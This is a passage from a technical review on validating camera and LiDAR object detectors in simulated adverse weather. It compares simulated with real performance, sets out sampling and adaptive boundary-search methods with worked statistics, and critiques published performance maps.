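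### Comparing the slope

A performance map has to show how quickly performance falls as conditions worsen, so testers should compare the change from one condition to the next as well as the level. Fokkinga and colleagues did so at the Eindhoven junction, using 60 labelled real frames and 1,000 simulated ones for each condition. The larger detector had these AP values:

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
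|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The simulation roughly matched the total drop in AP from a dry day to a rainy night (0.14, compared with 0.18 in the real images), but not the separate effects of darkness and rain. In the real images, AP fell by only 0.03 from a dry day to a dry night, and by another 0.15 on a rainy night. In the simulation, darkness lowered AP by 0.17, and rain at night raised it slightly. If the task required an AP of 0.60, a map made from the simulation would rule out all night driving, although the real detector would pass on a dry night.

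Each condition had only one short video, so anything else that differed between the two nights also affects the real figures. The detectors often missed the simulated trucks or mistook them for cars. Still, the result shows that testers need to compare the intermediate conditions as well as the best and the worst.

In 2021, Fursa and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, adjusting simulated effects to match a detector's measured performance in real conditions. They drove a racing car around tracks marked with cones and labelled 23,990 cones in 3,058 real images. Their detector, YOLOv3-tiny, had a mAP of 0.793 in good conditions and 0.587 with heavy water droplets on the lens. As the light faded, its mAP fell to 0.639 in late afternoon, 0.273 at sunset and 0.043 at dusk. They then drew translucent circles on clear images to simulate droplets, or darkened the images to simulate fading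 light, and strengthened the effect until the mAP matched each real value.

When they applied the same effects to images from a simulator, mAP fell at a similar rate but stayed 7 to 8 percentage points lower. They concluded that simulation could provide a lower bound on real performance. The similar slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because both curves show the effect of the same artificial changes on different backgrounds, not the effect of natural weather. The match with real weather is also to be expected, since adjusting a single setting can nearly always reproduce a single number. It doesn't show that the circles hide the same cones as real droplets. A gap of 7 points also can't persist in the dark, where the real mAP is only 0.043, or 4.3 points.

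### Why matching averages can hide disagreement

A detector could find 80 of 100 cars in real images and 80 of the same 100 in simulated copies, giving a recall of 0.80 on both. It may have missed the same 20 cars both times, or 20 in the real images and a different 20 in the simulated ones. In the second case, the two tests disagree about 40 cars, and a run-time predictor built from the simulated results would learn to warn about cars the detector finds in real images instead of the ones it misses.

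A detector can get the same average score on real and simulated images while making different errors, as happened with one of the KITTI sequences in the TNO study. The larger detector had an AP of 0.50 on both versions and missed about a third of the labelled vehicles in each, but it produced 1,099 false positives in the real images and 524 in the simulated ones. Some of the additional false positives in the real images were vehicles that had no label. A paired test, which compares the two versions frame by frame, showed a small but consistent difference in AP. Even that test would not detect errors that cancel out, because it only tests whether the average difference is zero.

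The remedy is to record whether the detector found each object in both the simulated and real versions, in neither, or in only one. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) did this for models that describe the inside of a car. The researchers rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, using a doll for the baby. For 89% of the features compared, the model was either right in both versions or wrong in both. Some of that agreement could be chance: if a model is right 90% of the time in each version and its errors are unrelated, its results will match 82% of the time. The scenes also had no weather. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) used a similar object-by-object comparison to measure the gap between simulation and reality, and applied it to rocks in images of lunar terrain.

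Some disagreement between paired objects is only noise, however. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) compared simulated images with copies made with the camera shifted by about a centimetre and turned by about one degree. The detector's results on individual objects differed noticeably even between these nearly identical images. Testers should measure this variation before attributing a mismatch to the simulator.

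Elmquist and colleagues propose comparing groups of similar objects, which also works for images that aren't paired. Their objects were small red and green cones in a laboratory and a hallway. They took a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around each cone and grouped it with cones whose labelled patches overlapped with its own by at least 80%. They then compared the detector's IoU scores on the real and simulated cones in each group using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of scores has to change to match the other. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one set and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the other, the distance is 0.1.

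The method also reports how many real cones have a simulated counterpart. Fewer than 20% of the green cones in the real laboratory had one in the simulated hallway, so a small distance between those two settings would not measure how similar most of the images are.

A detector trained on real images performed almost equally well in the real and the simulated laboratory, whereas one trained on simulated images performed very differently in the two. The simulation-to-reality gap therefore depends on the detector as well as on the simulator. Fokkinga and colleagues also found this at a busy junction, where real and simulated AP differed significantly for the small YOLOv8 but not for the large one in the unpaired test. An engineer who retrains or replaces the detector has to repeat the check.

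### Rankings or absolute figures

Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulated results. On the optimistic side, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) argues that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect images of changed conditions. It tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, on artificially degraded images and on real bad-weather images from ACDC. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) made the same kind of comparison and reports a correlation of 0.759 between performance on ACDC and average performance across all the artificial effects. It concludes that the artificial effects are reliable for relative comparisons.

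The correlation was below average for fog alone (0.349) and for artificial brightness changes compared with real night images (0.270). Results on artificial fog therefore account for only about 12% of the variation between models in the real images. These studies also rank different models under the same conditions, whereas an engineer with a performance map needs to rank different conditions for one model.

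The evidence on that point is mixed. Reway and colleagues found the right order in simulation, with free-road detection worst in fog and best by day. SHIFT, a large simulated driving data set from 2022, showed trends similar to those in the real images of BDD100K, but detectors did best in clear weather in SHIFT and under overcast skies in BDD100K. At the Eindhoven junction, the large detector did slightly worse on a dry night than on a rainy one in simulation, but much better on the dry night in reality.

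In some tests, absolute figures from simulated images have been close to those from real ones. The errors in the CARISSMA hall, 5.9% by day and 8.6% by night, are small enough for many purposes. On a long forest road in KITTI, the large YOLOv8 had an AP of 0.86 in real images and 0.88 in simulated ones. Elmquist and colleagues found almost no difference between the two for their detector trained on real images. But none of these scenes had fog or rain, and most were well lit.

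The evidence fits a division by conditions better than the usual compromise, which is to trust simulation for rankings and trends but not for absolute figures. In clear conditions and good light, simulated figures are often close to real ones in both level and order. In fog, at night and in rain, sometimes even the order is wrong. A simulated boundary in those conditions, where engineers most want a map, is therefore a hypothesis until someone has checked it with real images. Most of the tests on paired scenes date from before 2025. Better renderers may have narrowed the gap since, but the 2025 correlation for fog gives no reason to assume so.

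### Correcting a simulated map with a few real images

Real images can correct the simulated results as well as test them. The statistical method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots. The tester runs many simulated scenes and recreates a few real ones in the simulator, so that each of those has both a real and a simulated result. The corrected estimate is

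average of the many simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which also tests robots, calls the second term the rectifier, since it removes the simulator's systematic error.

Suppose a detector finds the car in 82% of 2,000 simulated scenes with 150 metres of visibility. In 100 paired scenes, it finds 80 cars in the simulated images and 70 in the real ones. The corrected recall is 0.82 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.72. If the detector finds 12 of the cars only in simulation and 2 only in the real images, the standard error is 0.037. The 100 real images alone would give a recall of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.046. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 150 real images to reach a standard error of 0.037.

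The gain depends on whether the simulated and real results agree scene by scene. If they don't, the correction can increase the variance of the estimate. For the detector that misses 20 cars in the real images and a different 20 in the simulated ones, the variance would be at least two and a half times that of an estimate from real images alone. The method of control variates avoids this by giving the simulated results less weight when they agree poorly with the real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) shows that, with the best weight and unlimited simulated data, the variance falls to (1 − *ρ*²) times that of an estimate from real images alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. Each real image is then as useful as about five without simulation if the correlation is 0.9, but only 1.1 if it is 0.3.

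These methods correct a single average, but an engineer can calculate a separate correction for each region of a performance map, such as clear days, light fog and dense fog. A single correction for the whole map would be wrong if the gap grows with fog density, as the CARISSMA results suggest it can. The real scenes must also be a fair sample of the region they correct, so images taken only on straight, empty roads won't correct a map for city traffic.

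In regions without real images, such as the densest fog, the engineer has to extend the correction from neighbouring regions or leave the map uncorrected and trust it less. Fog and rain halls can supply some of the missing pairs if someone has measured the fog or rain in them. Because real images are expensive, it makes sense to collect most of them where the simulated performance is close to the failure criterion. An error of 0.10 in recall can change whether the detector passes or fails there, but not where it finds almost everything or almost nothing.

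## Sampling the conditions and locating the performance boundary

The most direct way to make a performance map is to test every combination of conditions. Five environmental parameters at ten levels each give 100,000 combinations, or cells, and testing 100 objects in each cell requires 10 million objects. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) reports that it took 1.64 seconds per frame to simulate a LiDAR scan, run a detector on a laptop processor and plan the car's next move. At that speed, 10 million frames with one object each would take 190 days. Faster hardware shortens this considerably, but adding a sixth parameter at ten levels multiplies the time by ten.

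### What 100 objects buy

If a detector finds 90 of the 100 objects in a cell, its measured recall is 0.90, but its true recall under those conditions may be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives the range of true values that fit the count:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of objects, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 detections out of 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If the task requires a recall of 80%, the cell passes because the whole interval is above that threshold. With 85 detections, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%, which includes the threshold, so it is unclear whether the cell meets the requirement.

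The number of objects a cell needs depends on how close its recall is to the failure criterion. Telling a true recall of 0.82 from a required 0.80 takes about 1,400 objects. In dense fog, where a detector might find 3 objects out of 10, ten objects are enough to show that it fails, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.60, well below the required 0.80. A full grid uses 100 objects in each cell, which is far too few for the cell near the criterion and more than the dense fog cell needs.

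The formula also assumes that the objects are independent. If the 100 objects are one car in each of ten scenes, filmed for ten frames, the detector will tend to find or miss the car in all ten frames of a scene. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*f* − 1)*r*, where *f* is the number of frames per scene and *r* is the correlation between frames of the same scene. With *r* = 0.5, the 100 objects provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval for a recall of 0.90 widens to between 69% and 97%. Adding frames from new scenes therefore narrows the interval more than adding the same number from existing scenes.

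Rendering the same 100 scenes in every condition makes cells easier to compare, but anything unusual about those scenes affects the whole map in the same way.

### Covering the space with fewer tests

Random sampling draws each test's fog, rain, light and distance at random instead of from a grid. It is easy to run, and testers can stop at any time. If they draw conditions as often as those conditions occur in use, the average result estimates the average performance in use. But random points leave gaps. If a tester divides a parameter's range into ten intervals and draws ten values at random, three or four intervals stay empty on average.

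Latin hypercube sampling closes those gaps. To plan ten tests, the tester divides each parameter's range into ten intervals, uses each interval once, and combines the intervals of different parameters at random. Ten tests then cover ten levels of each of the five parameters, whereas a grid with only two levels of each would need 32 tests. The combinations may still be unevenly spread. For example, heavy rain might by chance occur only with a high sun. Some versions of the method therefore generate many sets of tests and keep the one that leaves the smallest gaps.

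In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) compared random sampling with Latin hypercube sampling on a simulated car approaching slow traffic in a bend. They varied the car's speed, the traffic's speed and the angle covered by the car's radar, recorded whether the car crashed, and fitted a boundary between crashes and safe stops. With 100 tests, the boundary from Latin hypercube sampling was at most 3.75 away from the one fitted to 1,000 tests, and the boundary from random sampling was at most 4.75 away.

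That is weak evidence for Latin hypercube sampling, because they drew only one sample of each size. The distance also appears to mix kilometres per hour with degrees, so it would change with the units. The number of tests mattered more than the method. The boundaries from the two methods were up to 4.5 apart with 100 tests and 1.25 apart with 1,000.

Testers can instead raise one intensity, such as fog density, until the detector first misses the object. Each scene gives one point on the boundary, and averaging over many scenes gives a single score, which is the basis of the average first failure coefficient. Halving the range is faster than moving up in small steps. If the detector passes in clear air and fails in the densest fog, testers try the middle, keep the half in which the result changes, and repeat. Seven tests locate the change to within 1% of the range. Halving works well for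 a single parameter when raising it only ever makes detection harder.

Testers can also use optimisation to search for failures. They need a number that shows how close each test came to failing, such as the detector's score for an object it should find. An evolutionary algorithm renders a set of scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores, changes them slightly, combines them, and repeats. This can find rare failures that random sampling would miss, but the search often settles in one area. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) reports that in preliminary runs the search covered only a tiny portion of the boundary until the researchers added a reward for results unlike those already found.

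### Testing near the boundary

Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the next test. Its usual basis is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts performance at untested conditions and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Its prediction is therefore most certain close to a test and less certain further away. The procedure has four steps:

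1. Fit a Gaussian process to all results so far.
2. Calculate the predicted performance and its standard deviation at each untested condition.
3. Run the next test where the prediction is close to the failure criterion and the standard deviation is high.
4. Add the result, refit, and repeat until the boundary is precise enough or the budget is used up.

The prediction and its variance at a condition *x* are

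prediction = *m* + *k*ᵀ(*K* + *s*²*I*)⁻¹(*y* − *m*)

variance = *v* − *k*ᵀ(*K* + *s*²*I*)⁻¹*k*

where *y* holds the results so far, *m* and *v* are the mean and variance assumed before any test, *k* holds the covariances between *x* and the tested conditions, *K* those among the tested conditions, and *s* is the standard error of a single test. *I* is the identity matrix.

The imaginary detector's recall rises with visibility and has to reach 0.80. The tester starts with 100 objects at each of three visibilities and measures a recall of 0.50 at 50 metres, 0.86 at 275 metres and 0.95 at 500 metres, each with a standard error of about 0.04. The tester assumes that recall has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and that recalls at visibilities *d* metres apart have a correlation of exp(−*d*²/(2 × 150²)), which is 0.95 for a difference of 50 metres and 0.14 for 300 metres.

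One common rule scores each candidate by twice its standard deviation minus the distance between its predicted recall and the criterion. The next test goes to the highest score. For candidates every 25 metres, some of the values are:

| Visibility | Predicted recall | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 m | 0.680 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 m | 0.727 | 0.070 | 0.067 |
| 225 m | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.089 |
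| 250 m | 0.816 | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| 350 m | 0.933 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The prediction at 250 metres is nearest to 0.80, but the one at 225 metres is more uncertain and gets the higher score. The prediction at 350 metres is even more uncertain, but the predicted recall there is so high that failure seems unlikely.

In the first round, the tester runs 100 objects at 225 metres and the detector finds 74. After refitting, the predicted recall is 0.751 at 225 metres and 0.799 at 250 metres, with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.029. The highest score is now at 250 metres. In the second round, the detector finds 82 objects there, and the refitted curve crosses 0.80 at about 247 metres.

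The estimate has hardly moved from the 241 metres given by the first three tests, but its standard deviation has fallen from about 29 metres to about 12. The tester has used 500 objects, whereas testing 100 objects at every 25 metres would have taken 1,900. That saving is modest in one dimension, and the method is mainly worth using when there are several parameters and the boundary takes up only a small part of the space.

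If each test gives only a pass or a fail, as in the study by Batsch and colleagues, a Gaussian process classifier estimates the probability of passing, and the boundary is where that probability crosses 50%. Their classifier's predictions were least certain near the limits of the parameter ranges because it had no data beyond them, so it helps to simulate slightly worse conditions than the system will meet. Batsch and colleagues left adaptive sampling as future work. They also note that the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of tests, so fitting it to ten times as many tests takes a thousand times as long.

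### How much adaptive search saves

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues developed an adaptive search method for autonomous vehicles in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation* (2018). Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), describes it in detail. The researchers define a performance boundary as a region where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in behaviour, so their rule for choosing tests contains no failure criterion. It multiplies the steepness of the fitted surface by the uncertainty, each raised to a chosen power, and tests where the product is largest. This suits abrupt changes, such as a vehicle suddenly taking another route, but the method might run few tests where recall declines gradually through 0.80.

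Gaussian processes become slow with many tests, so another version of the method looks only at the nearest tests already run. It chooses new tests where those results disagree and the existing tests are far apart. On an artificial function with two parameters and known boundaries, this version converged after 500 tests, compared with 1,100 for a Sobol sequence, a standard way of spreading points evenly. With three parameters, it needed 12,100 tests and the Sobol sequence needed 26,200. The adaptive search needed roughly half as many tests in both cases, but adding the third parameter multiplied the number of tests by about 24 for both methods.

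Parameters that have no effect on the result also make the search less effective. When Mullins added some, the nearest-neighbour version soon did no better than evenly spread points. Estimating each parameter's influence during the search, and shrinking the range of those that seemed not to matter, prevented most of this loss. With ten useless parameters, the share of tests near a boundary then fell by about 15% instead of 90%.

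The largest trial simulated an underwater vehicle on a mission with 18 parameters, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. Each method produced at least 850,000 usable runs. Adaptive search gave at least 50% more weight to the rarer kinds of boundary, but its tests were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary than evenly spread ones. This is a reason to reduce the number of parameters before starting the search when testing a perception model.

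*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) found that choosing tests where the model is least certain made them cluster in the same places. On one problem, these tests missed whole stretches of the boundary, and the largest error in its estimated position was worse than with random sampling. Methods that spread tests along the estimated boundary did better. A tester can get some of this benefit by rejecting any new test that is too close to an earlier one and by reserving a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for evenly spread points.

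### Finding failures, tracing the boundary and estimating a rate

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) distinguishes three tasks for which testers use a fitted model: finding any failure, locating the boundary between passing and failing, and estimating how often the system will fail. Tests that are useful for one task can be useless for another.

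An engineer looking for a fault needs only one convincing example, so the search can ignore most of the possible conditions. Tracing the performance boundary requires accurate predictions over a much larger range of conditions, with tests on both sides of the boundary. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often each condition occurs in use.

The difference is easy to see with numbers. Suppose dense fog makes up 1% of driving. A tester runs 500 tests in dense fog, where the detector misses 250 objects, and 500 in other conditions, where it misses 10. The detector has missed 26% of all test objects, but the expected miss rate in use is

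0.01 × 250/500 + 0.99 × 10/500 = 0.025,

or 2.5%. The correction is possible because the tester decided the number of tests in each condition beforehand and chose the scenes within each at random.

After an optimiser finds a foggy scene in which the detector misses a car, it tries small variations of that scene, and most of these fail as well. If 450 of its 500 foggy scenes end in a miss, the search is good at finding failures, but this doesn't mean that the detector misses 90% of cars in fog. Weighting the results by how often fog occurs can't correct the 90% figure. Tests placed near a performance boundary also can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, because they are chosen so that about half of them fail.

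Testing a model in conditions sampled at random from those of its use gives a valid estimate of its failure rate, but requires many tests when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use. The tester then weights each result by the probability of its condition in use divided by its known probability in the tests. In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied an adaptive form of importance sampling to a complete driving system in simulation, including its learned perception and control. Batsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which importance sampling shortened the evaluation of a car-following scenario by a factor of up to 100,000. However, they warn that the probabilities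 usually come from records of human driving, which may lack the situations that cause trouble for an automated vehicle.

Once a fitted performance map is accurate enough, an engineer can also get a rate by averaging it over the conditions of use, regardless of how the original tests were chosen. The map must then be accurate in ordinary conditions too, because an error of one percentage point in clear weather changes the average more than an error of 50 points in fog that occurs 1% of the time.

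### Describing the boundary to engineers

With one or two parameters, engineers can draw the boundary on a chart. With more, one option is to describe it with pairs of similar inputs in which one passes and the other fails. Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, searches for such pairs. It gives each input a margin that is positive for a pass and negative for a fail. For a simulated car that steers by camera, the margin is half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the lane's centre. The product of the two margins is negative only when the pair lies across the boundary, so the search minimises that product. It also favours pairs whose members are close to each other and far from the pairs already found.

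Riccio and Tonella then checked whether the failures could occur in practice by comparing the bends in the failing roads with US highway design guidelines. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads for a well-trained steering model met the guidelines, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained one. Someone testing a detector can apply the same check to weather and leave out boundaries that involve impossible combinations, such as heavy rain under a cloudless sky. The simulated car always drove on a clear day, so the study doesn't show how well the search works with fog or rain.

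Rules can describe the failure conditions more compactly. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that turns failures on real images into rules about simulator settings. It was tested on models that estimate a driver's head position or locate points on the face. SEDE first groups the failing real images by which parts of the network influenced the output. For each group, an evolutionary search finds simulator settings that produce varied images with a similar effect inside the network. SEDE then looks for nearby images on which the model fails, and for others close to these on which it succeeds. Finally, a rule-learning program finds the settings that separate the two sets.

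A rule might be "head turned more than 60 degrees and light from above 45 degrees". In the regions that such rules describe, the models' accuracy dropped by up to 80%. Retraining on new simulated images from those regions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Engineers can also use a rule to estimate how often its conditions will occur, such as how often drivers turn their heads that far in such light.

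Because SEDE starts with real failures, engineers don't waste effort on failures that exist only in the simulator, but it can't describe a cause that the simulator has no setting for. Rules of this kind also define regions with edges parallel to the axes. If the tolerable amount of fog falls steadily with distance, the rules approximate that sloping boundary with steps.

### Replacing the detector with a faster model

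Testers can also make each test faster. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a surrogate model, a small neural network that imitates a LiDAR detector without needing a LiDAR scan. Its inputs include each vehicle's position, speed, size and the percentage hidden from view, all of which the simulator can supply with little computation. It outputs the probability that the detector would find the vehicle and the likely error in position. It took 0.087 seconds per frame instead of 1.64, so the 10 million frames of the full grid would take 10 days instead of 190.

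The surrogate reproduced much of the detector's effect on driving. In a varied set of simulated journeys, cars collided with other vehicles 60 times when using a second detector, 63 times when using that detector's surrogate, and 23 times when given perfect knowledge of their surroundings. However, the median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector and 63 seconds with the surrogate. The surrogate also can't produce false positives. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the car's planner, so cars completed 82% of their routes on average with the detector and 94% with the surrogate.

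Small errors in a surrogate matter most near the boundary. In test scenes, the first detector had a recall of 0.476 and its surrogate 0.533. If the task required a recall of 0.50, the surrogate would pass and the detector would fail. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't study how uncertain the surrogate's predictions are, so a tester can't tell from the surrogate's output where it is likely to be wrong. It is safer to use the surrogate to choose test points, then run the real detector at them. Their surrogates also didn't take weather as an input. A surrogate that predicts the probability of detection from visibility and rain rate would itself be a performance map, and would need the same testing across all the conditions.

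### How a boundary comes out wrong

Varying one parameter at a time requires few tests, but it misses interactions, where two conditions together reduce performance more than expected from their separate effects. In the real images from the Eindhoven junction, darkness alone lowered the larger detector's AP by 0.03 and rain alone did not lower it, but together they lowered it from 0.79 to 0.61. If the required AP had been 0.70, a tester who varied only one condition at a time would have approved the detector for rainy nights.

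Predicting a combined effect from simpler tests sometimes works. In experiments with image classifiers for ships and cars, predictions for several simultaneous image degradations were acceptable when the degradations were small, or when accuracy fell at a constant rate over their whole range. Performance boundaries often lie where neither condition holds, because the degradation is severe and performance is falling at an increasing rate. Testers should therefore check the worst plausible pairs directly, which requires few tests because five parameters have only ten pairs.

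Some responses aren't monotone, meaning performance gets worse and then better again as a parameter changes. Suppose a detector fails in glare when the sun is between 2 and 6 degrees above the horizon, and again in the dark when the sun is more than 4 degrees below it. A tester who knows that the detector passes at 60 degrees and fails at −10 degrees repeatedly halves the range. The tests at 25, 7.5 and −1.25 degrees all pass, and the search converges on −4 degrees without testing any angle at which glare causes a failure. Schäfer and Cichon's locomotive software, which detected small cubes but not large ones, would mislead a tester in a similar way.

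Adaptive sampling can lead to the same mistake. In the worked example, the predicted recall at 350 metres is so high that the rule is unlikely to pick a test there, so it would probably miss a failure at that visibility. Evenly spaced tests are the best protection, and the gaps between them need to be smaller than the width of the narrowest failure that would matter. Catching the band of glare with certainty requires a test at least every 4 degrees.

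A Gaussian process also tends to fit a smooth curve across a sharp edge. Performance can change abruptly when a car switches on its headlights or a camera changes its exposure mode. Suppose recall is 0.40 below some visibility and 0.95 above it, and the nearest tests on either side are at 150 and 250 metres. A straight line between them crosses 0.80 at about 223 metres, but the true edge could be anywhere between the two tests. If it is at 240 metres, the map shows visibilities from 223 to 240 metres as acceptable, although the detector finds only 40% of objects there. The model's uncertainty estimate doesn't reveal this error, because it is calculated on the assumption that recall changes smoothly.

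A tester can detect an abrupt change in performance by predicting each new result before running the test and counting how often the result falls outside the predicted range. If these misses occur mostly in one region of the test conditions, the change may be there. If the cause is known, such as headlights switching on, fitting separate models on either side helps. Otherwise, the interval between the closest passing and failing conditions shows where the boundary lies more reliably than the fitted curve does. Halving that interval takes one more test condition, with enough objects to tell a pass from a fail.

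## Reading a performance map, with published examples

Researchers publish performance maps as heatmaps, curves or tables of scores by condition. Even a precise-looking map can mislead if its scores measure something other than failure, or if the testers held constant a condition that would have changed the result if varied.

### Fog, low sun and a stop sign

In the first round of the NIST study, Vassilev and colleagues ran each of the 972 combinations of weather and obstruction once. They ran five detectors on the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. For each distance from the stop sign, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores. They treat a large standard deviation, meaning the detectors disagree, as a sign of poor performance.

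Five weather parameters form ten pairs, so the study produced ten heatmaps per detector. The published example is for YOLOv8, with fog density on one axis and the sun's height on the other. The standard deviation is highest at the densest fog (66.67%) and the lowest sun (10 degrees below the horizon). Curves of YOLOv8's mean score against distance support the result for fog, since the score fell as the fog thickened, whether the sign was fully visible or partly hidden.

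Fog and low sun mattered most within the ranges tested. The three sun heights were −10, 23 and 57 degrees, one at night and two in full daylight. A study whose lowest sun height was 5 degrees might have ranked sun height differently.

Each of the heatmap's nine cells also pools 108 runs, covering every combination of cloud, rain, sun direction and obstruction. The paper calls the plotted value the standard deviation of the ensemble, but a single detector gives only one score for the sign in each image. The spread in a YOLOv8 heatmap presumably comes from differences between the pooled runs instead. If YOLOv8 scored 0.9 in half of them and 0 in the other half, the standard deviation would be 0.45. If it missed the sign in every run, the standard deviation would be zero, and the cell would look like the best on the map.

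### Disagreement is not error

The same problem affects the spread between the five detectors. Suppose each detector either finds the sign with a score of 0.9 or misses it and scores 0:

| Detectors that find the sign | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement is greatest when about half the detectors fail, and it disappears when they all do. It can therefore help locate the edge of a failure region, but not its interior. In one clear-weather run, for example, the researchers had changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast. As the car went from 35 to within 32 metres of the sign, the mean score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 and the spread narrowed, because the detectors now missed the sign.

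Vassilev and colleagues recognise this and treat a low mean with a low spread as a sign that the whole system has failed. That works in a test, where the researchers know that a road sign is present. On the road, the five detectors also give a low mean and a low spread when there is no road sign. All five had learned from the same collection of photographs, COCO, which makes them more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

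The detectors were trained on photographs, so a foggy CARLA image is unfamiliar to them both because of the fog and because a game engine rendered it. They passed the test in clear simulated weather with an unobstructed sign, so rendering alone did not make them fail. But the difference in their performance between clear and foggy simulated images measures the effect of fog only if rendering reduces their performance as much in fog as in clear air. Training the detectors on clear simulated images first would reduce the problem, but the map would then describe different detectors from the ones tested here.

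### What the individual runs show

The paper presents four runs from the first round in detail. A parked ambulance partly hid the sign in all of them:

| Weather | Distance at which the mean score reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | just under 14 m |
| Heavy rain at night | about 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain and some cloud by day | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | 11–12 m |

With no ambulance and in clear weather, the mean passed 0.75 well before the required 25.55 metres. The ambulance therefore reduced the detection distance by at least 12 metres, and the worst weather reduced it by only about two more. The study presents these runs as evidence of how weather and obstruction combine, but the sign may have been hard to see past the ambulance until the car was close. To measure the effect of weather, a reader would need results for the same four weather settings without the ambulance.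 The study included such runs but reports them mainly as averages.

Distance affected every run. At 12.5 metres, the sign covers about four times as many pixels as at 25 metres, and in foggy scenes there is half as much fog in the way. A map that gives one score for a whole approach doesn't show this effect. In the second round, which added 1,056 scenarios, the altered sign had a mean score of about 0.40 at the required distance in clear weather, and about 0.02 with thick fog and a low sun. But the score in the foggy run reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, while in clear weather it became steadily high only at about 8 metres, so which run looks worse depends on the distance at which they are compared.

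Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the mean score rose above 0.75 at 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the required 6. At 25 mph, the mean score was still zero at the required 19 metres, with almost no spread between the detectors, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. The runs confirm that an obstruction can delay or interrupt detection, and that all five detectors can miss a real sign together. They don't show that CARLA's fog or low sun affects detectors as the real conditions do, because the researchers report neither in these runs.

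### Raising the intensity until the detector fails

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, looked for the point at which each image first causes a failure. They took 60 frames from dashboard cameras and 40 photographs from COCO. To each one they added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness at an intensity from 0 to 1. For an image *x* and a detector *M*, the first failure coefficient (FFC) is

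FFC(*x*) = the smallest *i* at which *M*(*x* with intensity *i*) differs from *M*(*x*).

The algorithm records the detector's output on the clean image, then raises the intensity of the simulated condition in steps of 0.025 until the output differs from the original. Outputs differ if the class changes or if the new box no longer overlaps the original one enough. The intensity at which this first happens is the image's first failure coefficient (FFC), which is set to 1 if the detector never fails. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean FFC over all images. For example, if a detector first fails at 0.30 on one image and 0.70 on another, and never fails on a third, its AFFC is (0.30 + 0.70 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

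The four detectors had these AFFC values:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rain | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shadow | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Darkness | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
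| Average | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

Faster R-CNN did best in every condition, but the size of its overall lead depends on which conditions are averaged. Brightness alone accounts for more than a third of its lead over YOLOv11s, and fog for about a twentieth, so the fog row is a better guide to performance in fog than the average is.

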